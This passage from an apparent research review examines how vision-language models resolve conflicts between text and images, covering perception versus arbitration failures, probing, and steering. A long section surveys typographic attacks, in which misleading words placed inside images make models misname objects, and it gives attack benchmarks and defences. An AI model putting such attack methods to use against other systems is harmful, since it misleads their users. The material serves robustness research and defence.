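The main disagreement with the evidence-strength explanation is over whether a model's preference can be predicted. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* concludes that no single factor reliably predicts which form a model will favour. Barua and colleagues, however, predict most of the variation in models' preferences from the prior and the strength of each source measured alone.

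These results don't directly contradict each other. Barua and colleagues always put the image before the passage and fitted separate weights for each dataset, so they held constant much of what Lee, Yoon and Kim varied. Lee, Yoon and Kim counted which answer won, but did not use the strength of each passage to predict the winner. Several measurements together can also predict an outcome that none of them predicts alone.

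Much of the variation fits the evidence-strength explanation. A long table of connections is harder to use than a short one, so its evidence should be weaker. Barua and colleagues point out that measuring the evidence at each level of complexity would show whether this is the reason or the weights change as well. In *When Modalities Conflict* (2025), models became steadily less likely to follow a source as its uncertainty grew relative to the other source's. When the two uncertainties were nearly equal, the models' predictions switched between the sources from layer to layer. When given a single passage, most open models in Lee, Yoon and Kim's study adopted it about equally often in either form, so small influences may have decided many of the conflicts between two passages.

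The strength of visual evidence also depends on how the experimenter prepares it. Barua and colleagues shrank their document scans to about a fifteenth of their original pixel count, to match the size of their photographs. Full-size scans would probably have given stronger visual evidence and led the models to follow the text less often.

The effect of order is harder to explain with the formula. Each source's strength is measured alone, so it doesn't depend on which source later comes first. With fixed weights, the formula therefore predicts that the model will favor the same source in both orders. The reversals must come from a change in the weights or from an effect of position that the formula leaves out, so a weight measured with one layout may not describe the model with another.

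A similar problem arises with three sources. When Yan and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 only an image and a sentence, the models favoured the image. When a recording supporting a third answer was added, they favoured the sentence. If the models simply added up the evidence, a recording unrelated to either of the first two answers should not have changed which of them was more likely.

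One experiment could test both positions. Researchers would choose questions about visible objects and prepare the evidence for each answer as a text passage, an image of that passage and a photograph. They would measure a model's preference with no evidence, with each source alone, and with every pair in both orders, including pairs of the same form. They would then fit the weights on one dataset and use them to predict which source the model favors in others.

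A formula with fixed weights cannot predict a reversal caused by order alone, so the test is how much must be added to it. If a single adjustment for order made its predictions accurate on every dataset, a model's preferences would vary but remain predictable. The fourth position would be right if every combination of dataset, order and form needed new weights, because the formula would then only summarise results after the fact.

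### The strongest current models

Few of these findings concern the strongest models of late 2026. Most come from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and there appears to be no published test of the newest flagship models on conflicts between prompt text and photographs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested only on passages and images of passages. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on single sentences and, in Li and colleagues' study of 20 models, on scenes where the misleading words were on signs rather than in the prompt. The most recent relevant result is for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which repeated a false document's claim about a photograph in about a third of Basavaraj and Chandel's questions.

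Newer models still differ in how well they use text and images. *ChemArgus* (2026) presents chemistry problems with each figure either as an image or as a written description of the same content. With images, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower than with descriptions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher. On single steps of the problems, however, Claude Opus 5 scored 3.2 points higher with images.

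The two versions never conflicted, so these scores don't show which one a model would follow if they did. But they suggest a way to test whether models follow the stronger evidence when sources conflict. If they do, GPT-5.6-Sol should follow a false description of a chemistry figure more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash does, provided that the two models weight their sources similarly.

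## Do models fail to see the evidence or fail to use it?

A VLM that calls a blue banana yellow may have failed to register the blue, which would be a perception failure. Or it may have registered the blue but still answered from its language prior, which would be an arbitration failure, a fault in how the model resolves conflicts between the image and the prior. A better vision encoder or a sharper image could correct a perception failure but would do little to correct an arbitration failure, which requires training or steering that changes how the model resolves these conflicts.

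A model that perceives images poorly should make errors even when neither the question nor the model's prior favours a wrong answer. If the model instead perceives well but weighs conflicting cues poorly, it should answer correctly from the image alone and go wrong only when another cue disagrees. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a property such as colour from a model's internal vectors. Probing has revealed a third possibility, that the information reaches the language backbone in a form the backbone can't use to answer.

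| What happens to the visual information | Question with no misleading cue | Probe | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never captures it | Wrong answer | Fails | Better encoder, higher resolution |
| The model captures it but can't express it | Wrong answer | Succeeds | Training that connects the encoder's output to words |
| Another cue overrides it | Right answer | Succeeds | Training on conflicts, steering |

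### Simple shapes and look-alike images

The best-known evidence of poor perception comes from *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024), which tested four leading models of the time on BlindTest, a set of seven tasks with lines, circles and squares. The models averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. They counted the crossings of two lines correctly 57% of the time. They could read a word and recognise a red circle, but when the circle was drawn around one letter of the word, they named the right letter only 79% of the time. Many errors disappeared when the shapes were further apart. As *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) points out, such plain drawings offer no context or language prior to rely on, so a conflict with text can't explain the errors.

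Newer models still fail some visual tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported results for six models on 85 items, including counting connected shapes and listing line crossings in order. GPT-5.5 did best with nine correct answers (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 had three. Three people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5 got two items right without seeing the images, so guessing contributed little. These tasks also require a model to scan a picture and keep track of what it has found, so the low scores do not measure perception alone.

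*GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested 19 models on basic spatial judgements about screenshots, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 31%. Models have improved faster on other tasks. In the *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) task group where VLMs scored lowest, accuracy rose from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Other work traces errors to the encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) identifies pairs of images that have similar vectors in CLIP but different ones in DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions. For each pair, the researchers wrote a question about a visible difference, and a model scored only if it answered correctly for both images. All the VLMs they tested, including GPT-4V, struggled.

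If an encoder gave two images identical vectors, no later part of the model could tell them apart. If the vectors are only similar, the small difference between them may still be enough. The search also compared a single vector for each whole image, whereas a VLM usually receives a vector for each region, which can preserve details that the single vector loses. Still, encoders do lose detail that better training can recover. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning several CLIP models helped them distinguish pairs like these, which differ in features such as orientation, quantity or viewpoint.

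VLMs can fail on simple shapes even when their encoders capture the necessary information. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the encoders of two small open VLMs, both before and after the connector. The probes judged whether two circles touch or overlap and counted line crossings with at least 99.47% accuracy. The necessary information had therefore reached the language backbone, but the models did worse on BlindTest than the four commercial ones. Since there was no misleading text to override the image, the backbone most likely could not turn the information into words.

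Asking a model the same question after changing an image can reveal an error without showing its cause. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models kept their answer about a visual illusion after an edit had made the opposite answer true. They may have failed to detect the change, or they may have detected it and still repeated a memorised answer. Tests that swap one radiograph for another have the same ambiguity.

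### Recoloured objects

A large, plain difference, such as the colour of a single object, makes poor perception a less likely explanation. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, collected pictures of objects with a well-known colour, such as strawberries, and recoloured them while keeping their texture and shading. They asked three models either "What color is this strawberry?", which the image answers, or "What color are most strawberries?", which general knowledge answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

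| Model | "This", normal colour | "This", altered colour | "Most", normal colour | "Most", altered colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 82 | 82 | 84 | 38 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85 | 84 | 87 | 47 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87 | 83 | 85 | 43 |

When the question was about the picture, the altered colour lowered the models' scores by four points or less. Most of the remaining errors were disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange. The models did much worse when they had to ignore the picture. When shown a blue strawberry, they often answered that most strawberries are blue. This is also an arbitration failure, but the perceptual evidence displaces knowledge that the model has.

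Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the internal state after each layer. This shows which word the model would favour if processing stopped there. When they asked LLaVA-NeXT what colour most strawberries are, the usual colour gained probability in the middle-to-late layers, but the colour in the picture often overtook it near the end. When they asked what colour this strawberry is, the picture's colour was already well ahead by the middle layers. The prior therefore has an early influence, but the image usually determines the final answer.

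They could also change whether the model answered from the picture or from its prior. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states for the two questions and added it to the state at the last word of the prompt, over about four layers. Of the colour answers that had followed the prior, 90 to 94% switched to the colour in the picture. The added vector was an average over many objects and colours, so it could hardly have supplied the right colour for each one. That information must have come from the model's own processing of the image, in a form the model could use. Steering in the other direction, from the picture's colour to the usual one, worked in only 46 to 57% of cases.

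In Xie and Alanwar's experiment with recoloured photographs, naming the object lowered the probability of the altered colour by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and six VLMs reported the altered colour on 64 to 79% of clean images. For things with no usual colour, such as cars and cups, naming the object did not lower the probability of the colour shown and sometimes raised it.

Errors made up 21 to 36% of answers, and the name accounts for only a small part of them. The prior may account for more, because a purple banana still looks like a banana and can evoke "yellow" without the name. Poor perception and disagreements over shades could explain the rest.

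Xie and Alanwar also removed the colour from the photographs in six steps. In five of the six models, the name became more influential as the colour faded. With a clean image, the name reduced the probability of the correct colour by a relative 6 to 12%, and at the fourth step by 10 to 36%. The prior therefore has more influence when perception is weak, as the evidence-strength explanation predicts, and a single error can involve both failing to see the evidence and failing to use it.

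### Does the blue disappear inside the model?

Most answers in these experiments follow the image. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026), the most direct study of arbitration, examines the cases that do not. The researchers tested ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters on 493 recoloured objects from Golovanevsky and colleagues' collection. They used the logit lens to find the layer at which the picture's colour first gained a stable lead over the object's usual colour. On average, this was between 36 and 71% of the way through the network. At the final layer, the picture's colour was ahead in 58 to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

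If poor perception caused the failures, the models should have represented the altered colour less clearly when they failed. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared each model's internal state for the recoloured object with its state for the normal one. The distance between the two was about the same whether the model went on to favour the picture's colour or the usual one, with ratios of 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models. Probes could already identify the colour a tenth of the way through every network, scoring above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their confidence scores were almost the same whichever colour the model favoured.

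The average gap between the two colours' scores at the final layer did predict a model's success (a correlation of 0.85 across seven models). This adds little, because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues defined success as the picture's colour having the higher final score, so the average gap and the share of successes measure nearly the same thing.

The method used to identify failures is also a problem. By that method, InternVL2-8B favoured the usual colour in about 43% of cases, but in a later experiment on 293 of the images, the same model gave the right colour 84% of the time. In InternVL2 and one other model, the picture's colour ranked between 69th and 559th among the candidates for the next token, so the next word was probably not a colour. Some supposed failures may therefore have ended in correct answers, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. This is less of a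 problem for LLaVA-OneVision, which ranked the correct colour near the top, but that model had only 22 failures.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then showed a model the blue banana and replaced its internal states at one layer with those it had produced for a yellow banana. This changed 60 to 84% of all answers from the picture's colour to the object's usual colour. Replacing only the states of the visual tokens produced most of this effect, and replacing only those of the text tokens produced almost none. The visual tokens at that layer therefore carry colour information that the model uses when it answers correctly. The experiment does not show what happens to that information when the model answers wrongly, because copying in the states from the yellow banana removes the evidence for blue.

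A better test is to strengthen the signal from the image and see whether wrong answers become right. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this with a vector computed from the difference between recoloured and normal images. Their best settings raised accuracy by only 2.0 to 3.8 points in three models, equal to between a seventh and about three tenths of the errors. Golovanevsky and colleagues changed at least 90% of the answers they targeted, but they applied their vector only where the model had answered wrongly, so they did not count any right answers it might spoil. They also computed the vector from the difference between two questions instead of two images, and applied it later in the network. It is unclear which of these differences contributes most to the gap in results.

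The opposite failure seems more common on these images. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) found that five models answered with the picture's colour by default, and that the prior overrode this default only through a small set of attention heads in the later layers.

### Information that a probe can read but the model can't use

The conclusion that models "already see" relies on probes, which researchers train on labelled examples to find any pattern that separates blue from yellow. The model's later layers had no such training and may not respond to the pattern a probe finds, so a successful probe may not show that the model can use the evidence.

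A probe can find information in a model's internal state that the model doesn't use. Suppose the state has two entries, x₁ and x₂. The second is +1 when the object is blue and −1 when it is yellow, but the later layers compute the answer from x₁ alone. A probe that reads x₂ will always identify the color correctly, even though changing x₂ will never change the answer. More generally, if the later layers apply a matrix M to the state, information along any direction u for which Mu = 0 can't affect the answer, however easily a probe can find it.

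BlindTest suggests that something like this happens in practice. Probes solved two tasks almost perfectly from the vectors that reached the backbone, but the models could not do the tasks reliably. These errors were not arbitration failures, because there was nothing to arbitrate, so a probe's success does not prove that a model can use the information. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the colour, such as an artefact of the recolouring. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure reflects any difference between two images, and that their probes only partly address this problem.

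To show that a model can use information, researchers need to get it to change its answer. One method is to remove the competing cue. When Wang and colleagues removed the transcript from clips of people speaking, their model recognised the sentiment in many clips it had got wrong before, so the voice and face had been usable. Another method is to steer the model without giving it the answer, as Golovanevsky and colleagues did.

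These methods also have limits. Removing a misleading cue from the question may change how the model processes the image, and steering can push a model into states it never reaches on its own. But both at least test whether the model can use the visual information it has encoded.

### Soccer and volleyball

Another approach is to ask the model about each step. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, used captions with a missing word. In their example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The wording suggests volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. Fang and colleagues divided the task into four stages:

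1. Identifying the evidence: is soccer being played in the image?
2. Identifying who is doing what: are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball?
3. Rejecting the tempting alternative: are the women playing volleyball, and are the men playing soccer?
4. Deciding: which word completes the caption?

They selected captions that a model completed wrongly without the image. A case was biased if the model gave the same wrong word after seeing the image, and unbiased if the image led it to correct the word. The table shows accuracy at the first three stages, in per cent, with biased cases before the slash and unbiased ones after it:

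| Model | Identifying the evidence | Identifying who does what | Rejecting the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 93 / 99 | 88 / 94 | 16 / 60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 / 78 | 74 / 89 | 26 / 58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 86 / 94 | 89 / 96 | 25 / 53 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 84 / 95 | 84 / 98 | 30 / 61 |

Biased and unbiased cases differ most in how well models reject the tempting alternative. The average gap on this measure was 33.7 points, compared with 9.8 for identifying the evidence and 10.7 for identifying who does what. For example, a model may agree both that the women are playing soccer and that they are playing volleyball.

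The high scores at the first two stages may overstate what the models see, because the correct answer there is always "yes". At the third stage it is always "no", so a model that tends to agree with any question would produce the same general pattern. That tendency alone would not explain why the gap is so much wider at the third stage. The third stage also nearly repeats the final question. A model that takes the women to be playing volleyball will say so when asked directly and will also write "volleyball" in the blank. Failing to reject the alternative may therefore be another result of the same mistake rather than its cause.

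When a model answered all the questions in the first three stages correctly, it also completed the caption correctly in about 90 to 98% of cases. Accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower when the wording very strongly favoured the wrong word, so the prior can still affect the decision, but only in a small share of these cases. Fang and colleagues also showed that in some captions, a small rephrasing such as "holding in front of her" instead of "holding up to her" changed the final word but not the model's answers about the picture. They selected these examples to show that the effect exists, not to measure how common it is.

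This seems to contradict Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who place the failure after perception, but the two studies separate perceiving evidence from using it in different ways. With a probe, information can count as perceived even if the model cannot express it, whereas Fang and colleagues count it only if the model answers questions about it correctly. Failures in their first three stages may therefore include errors that other researchers would attribute to arbitration, such as agreeing that the women are playing volleyball because women on a beach often do. Model size also matters, since Gemma 3 12B passed all three stages on 935 captions and the 4-billion-parameter version on only 193.

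### When sound and picture disagree

In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models that process video with sound whether a clip's sound and picture matched. In a mismatched clip, a dog might bark on screen while an engine revs. The researchers argue that VideoLLaMA2-7B detects such conflicts in its middle layers but that a prior then overrides this information. Here "prior" means a habit of answering "yes" or "no" rather than an expectation about objects such as bananas.

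Switching off attention heads one at a time identified 21, mostly in layers 15 to 18, whose removal led to more errors on conflicting clips. According to the logit lens, the answer did not settle until about layer 25. Three ways of retraining the model to combine sound and picture more closely changed how often it answered "yes", but left its accuracy at 49 to 50%, no better than the original's 52%.

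The evidence that the model detects the conflict is weak. The search for heads used 100 clips and counted a head if removing it changed the error rate by one percentage point, or one clip. A model that performs at chance may also never have detected the conflict. Sudheer and colleagues call the link between the middle and late layers correlational, and suggest dampening the preferred answer in layers 20 to 24 to see whether accuracy improves.

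They also report that another model, InternVideo2, fell from 60% accuracy on the full benchmark to 28% on conflicting clips, which they take as a sign that the conflict misled it. But "no" was the correct answer for 92% of those clips, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 8% without being misled by anything in them.

### How far each failure explains the errors

Comparing a model's errors with and without misleading text roughly shows how much each failure contributes. In Deng and colleagues' study, false descriptions of photographs raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's error rate from 21% to 71% and GPT-4o's from 22% to 29%, while Claude Sonnet's stayed at about a third. Misleading text was therefore the main problem for LLaVA-NeXT, but the two stronger models made most of their errors even without it.

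This comparison can exaggerate arbitration failure, because a model may get the right answer from an image that gives it only weak evidence. In the formula of Barua and colleagues, suppose the visual evidence is e_V = −1, the text evidence is e_T = 4, and the model has no prior preference. From the image alone, the model gives the image's answer a probability of 73%. When it adds the two sources with equal weights, its preference is 4 − 1 = 3, and it gives the text's answer a probability of 95%. Bayes' rule requires these equal weights, yet the model's answer would count as an arbitration failure. Clearer visual evidence or less trust in the text would help this model, but changing how it combines the two would only hide the imbalance.

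The case for poor perception is strongest on tasks that require fine spatial detail, where models fail even without a misleading cue. Some of the detail is lost in the encoder, but probes on BlindTest suggest that some is lost later, when the backbone has to put it into words. A better encoder alone may therefore not fix these failures.

Arbitration failure is well supported where removing the text or steering the model restores the right answer, as with the speaker's voice and face and with many recoloured objects. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' broader claim that VLMs "already see well" goes beyond this evidence, because they tested models on the colour of one large object in a clear picture, which is among the easiest things for a model to perceive.

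## Written words in images: what typographic attacks show

In most of the experiments described so far, the misleading words came in the prompt. A typographic attack puts them in the image instead, so the model receives them as pixels, along with the object they mislabel. If the model answers with the written word, the error could come from a preference for lexical content (what words mean, wherever they appear), but not from a preference for the text channel.

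### Units that respond to a thing and to its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described typographic attacks on CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and proposed testing whether written words could mislead it. In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

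The researchers traced such errors to units they called multimodal neurons. A neuron here is a unit in the network whose value depends on the image, and a multimodal neuron responds to one concept in several forms. In its summary of the work, OpenAI describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. OpenAI compares it to a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs of Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

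CLIP's training encourages units that respond to both an object and its written name. A photograph of a spider and a book cover with "spider" in the title may both have captions containing that word, so a unit that responds to both images helps match each with its caption. However, a later step that uses only this unit's output cannot distinguish the animal from the word.

Goh and colleagues found a "finance" neuron in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and by activating it they got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. As a made-up example, suppose the neuron's activation is 2 for a piggy bank and 3 for a row of dollar signs. A photograph of a dog with dollar signs on it would then activate the neuron more than a real piggy bank would.

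A shared unit makes the error possible but not inevitable, because other units still respond to the dog. The outcome depends on which signal is stronger. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP's signals for words and ink colours, using pictures of colour words in various inks. The word vectors were about twice as long as the ink-colour vectors (6.36 against 2.99). The ink-colour vectors also pointed in similar directions to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79, where 1 means the same direction.

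When the researchers replaced one word's vector with another's, CLIP then always preferred the new word. The same operation on ink colours worked in only 37% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that their method may understate how well CLIP represents ink colour if that information is spread more widely than their vectors capture.

### Handwritten notes beside everyday objects

For *SCAM*, a test on real photographs, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) put sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words next to objects. The 1,162 photographs include 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. In a control version, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note.

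The first test covered 99 CLIP-type encoders and checked whether each image's vector was closer to the name of the object or to the written word. The handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually matched the image to the written word instead of the object.

They then asked VLMs "What entity is depicted in the image?" and offered the same two options. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

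| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
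| LLaVA-Llama-3-8B | 98.1 | 39.5 |

Every model recognised the objects almost perfectly when the writing was covered, so poor perception does not explain the errors. Larger models generally did better, with exceptions such as Gemma 3 12B. The prompt also lists the misleading word as an option, which weakens the test because the model receives the word in both the image and the prompt. However, the prompt lists the object's name too, which should roughly cancel out the advantage.

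Good models now easily handle sticky notes with unrelated words, but better-chosen words still mislead them. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested four VLMs on SCAM and two harder sets, SceneTAP and SELF. In SceneTAP the text fits naturally into the scene, and in SELF a VLM chose the misleading text to suit the context. The table shows accuracy in per cent, including results on SELF with the researchers' proposed defence.

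| Model | SCAM photographs | SceneTAP | SELF | SELF with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 | 76.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 | 63.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 | 39.2 |

GPT-4.1-mini almost never fails on SCAM but gets nearly half of SELF wrong, so a high score on one set of attacks is weak evidence of robustness to others.

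### The word's meaning matters more than its appearance

Words in an image might mislead a model because of what they mean or because their bold lettering stands out. To separate these explanations, Lu and colleagues altered the writing in 600 images and tested two VLMs. Average accuracy was 88.9% without the misleading text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, changing its font or lowering its contrast raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning, for example by replacing "pen" with "object", raised it to 86.6%.

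The word's relevance to the question mattered most. If the question is about the colour of a cloth, the written name of a colour is much more likely to change the answer than an unrelated noun. Among words relevant to the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher when the word also fitted the picture. For irrelevant words, fitting the picture made little difference.

This pattern fits the evidence-strength explanation, because a word that isn't a possible answer to the question provides no evidence for any answer. The pattern is harder to explain if models simply favor anything written.

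The QuISE defence uses this finding. The VLM first picks out text that might influence its answer. Other software then makes two copies of the image, replacing that text with different words unrelated to the question or the picture. If the VLM gives the same answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer the VLM gave for the original image.

The QuISE defence corrected 68 to 75% of the errors caused by the attacks and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong. Asking the models to inspect suspicious text before answering corrected only 19 to 29% of the errors. However, on ordinary questions about text in images, QuISE reduced Qwen2.5-VL's score to 80% of its original value. The method has to predict which words are misleading, and it sometimes removes words that the question is about.

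### Attention heads that carry written words

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the part of CLIP's encoder that picks up printed words. They studied the class token, a vector that gathers information from the whole image for classification. They printed wrong labels on photographs and trained probes to identify either the object or the printed word from this vector at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. The probe at the final layer identified the word more than 99% of the time.

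To find the attention heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image fell on that area. They then switched heads off one by one, starting with the head with the highest share, by stopping them from writing to the class token. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on mislabelled images, and stopped before accuracy on normal images fell by a full percentage point. They switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest encoder and no more than about 10% in any encoder.

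The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this change for five encoders, from smallest to largest. In the reading test, CLIP has to match pictures of words to a short list of candidates. The last column gives the result of a simpler defence, which uses text-recognition software to find text and then blurs it.

| Encoder | Mislabelled images | Normal images | Reading words | Mislabelled images, text blurred instead |
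|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 | 80.8 |

Switching off a few heads recovered 60 to 73% of the accuracy lost to the printed labels, with almost no loss in ordinary object recognition. Reading scores also dropped, which confirms that the same heads carry the misleading word and support reading. Blurring is a better defence, but it does not show how the encoder makes the mistake.

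Hufe and colleagues also varied how much these heads attended to the image, rather than switching them off. The more the heads attended to the image, the more likely CLIP was to choose the printed label. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone that the heads play a causal role.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, select heads in a different way. A head may attend to an area without passing on much of what is there, so they measure both. They pick a random direction in the head's output and calculate, for each image region j:

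A_j(V_j − F)

A_j is the attention the region gets, V_j is how strongly its value vector points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all regions. The result is large and positive when a region gets a lot of attention and contributes more than average in that direction. They repeat this for many random directions and switch off the heads whose positive values fall mainly on text.

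This raised accuracy under attack by 8 to 36 points in the same five sizes of CLIP encoder, depending on the encoder and dataset. Averaged over four datasets, accuracy was about 6 points higher than with Dyslexify when both methods used the same small set of images to find the heads. Accuracy on normal images fell by an average of about half a point. Liu and colleagues report no test of how well the altered encoders read, but the loss in reading ability is probably similar to Dyslexify's, since both methods target heads that carry written words.

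The gains almost disappeared when Liu and colleagues did the same to the encoders inside seven VLMs. On questions about images with misleading text, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points for three Qwen3-VL models, 1.5 to 1.7 for two Gemma 3 models and at most 0.2 for two InternVL3.5 models.

A likely reason is that a VLM usually receives a vector for every region instead of a single summary. Even with the selected heads switched off, the regions that show the word can carry it to the backbone through other heads. Hufe and colleagues expected this problem with their method. Some of the VLMs' errors may also have been unrelated to the written words, which would leave fewer errors for the method to fix.

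### A cat marked "DOG"

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models a line drawing of a cat with "DOG" written across it and the instruction "Name the animal you see". Six, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, said "Dog" in all 50 trials. Grok 4 Fast said "Dog" 38 times and "Cat" 12 times. When the instruction was in Chinese, all seven said "Dog" every time.

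In this test, the misleading word appeared only in the image, so it is a clearer example than SCAM of written content overriding what a picture shows. But all 50 trials used the same drawing, so they show how consistent the models are on that drawing and can't show how common the error is. In the same study, a picture of fruit with partly swapped labels had only a modest effect.

The test conditions also made the models more likely to answer with the written word. Zheng and colleagues suppressed the models' reasoning and allowed only a short answer, which ruled out a reply such as "a cat labelled DOG". They also note that the drawing had little visual detail and that a realistic picture might have changed some models' answers. Testing the same drawing without the word, and a photograph of a cat with the word, would help show how much of the result came from weak visual evidence and how much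 from excessive trust in the label.

### Did the question say which cue to report?

A model that reads out a word is not wrong if the question allows that answer. The correct answer to "Name the animal you see" is fairly clearly the cat, and the correct answer to SCAM's question about what the image depicts is the object. Tests with coloured words are often less clear. In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025), the instruction is "Describe the color in this image in one word", and the image might show the word "white" in yellow letters on a blue background. The wording is deliberately ambiguous, and white, yellow and blue are all reasonable answers.

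Teker and colleagues showed six older open VLMs colour words written in a different colour of ink and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" They call the wording intentionally underspecified but count only the ink colour as correct. Most models usually gave the written colour. Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour, while LLaVA gave it 54% of the time.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. Qwen2-VL-7B was right 60% of the time when asked for "the ink color of the text". A longer instruction to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour lowered this to 31%, perhaps because it drew attention to the word. Across further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. The model could therefore detect the ink colour, and most of its errors came from reporting the wrong cue.

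CLIP can't follow instructions, so its results on the same images are harder to interpret. Teker and colleagues had it choose among ten sentences of the form "The text is written in red color". It picked the right ink color for 20% of the conflicting images, but with sentences of the form "The text says RED" it picked the right word for 98%. The sentence about red ink also contains the word "red", so an image of the word RED may match it well regardless of the ink color.

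In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), conflicting cues lowered accuracy for nearly all the models, but 37 of 43 reported the word and the colour about equally well. When a word conflicted with an object, the models did better with the word. The paper suggests that colours are about as easy to extract as words, whereas objects are harder. The evidence-strength explanation would again predict this pattern.

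Good results on such tests may also depend on receiving the question as text. According to *What Color Is the Text?* (2025), models that handle ordinary colour-word tests still make errors when the question is also written in the image, so that the vision encoder has to process both the question and the distracting word.

### The Stroop effect in people

These tests are modelled on one that the psychologist John Ridley Stroop published in 1935. People have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. The conflicting word slows them down and leads them to make more errors.

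The Stroop effect depends on reading. Children who can't yet read are not slowed by words, so researchers test them with pictures, for example by asking them to say "day" when shown a picture of the moon. *The temporal dynamics of the Stroop effect* reports that a strong effect appears after only a short exposure to reading. The effect does not simply grow with reading skill. Adults are better at suppressing the word, and *The developmental pattern of stimulus and response interference* reports that they show less interference than 7- and 8-year-olds.

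A common explanation is that people read words far more often than they name colours, so reading becomes more automatic. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* cites evidence that bilingual people experience more interference from words in their first language, but also studies in which children who read poorly had at least as much interference as other children.

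CLIP resembles people in that a word must mean something to have its full effect. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the colour words into nonsense, CLIP named the right ink about 78% of the time. The likeness is limited in other ways:

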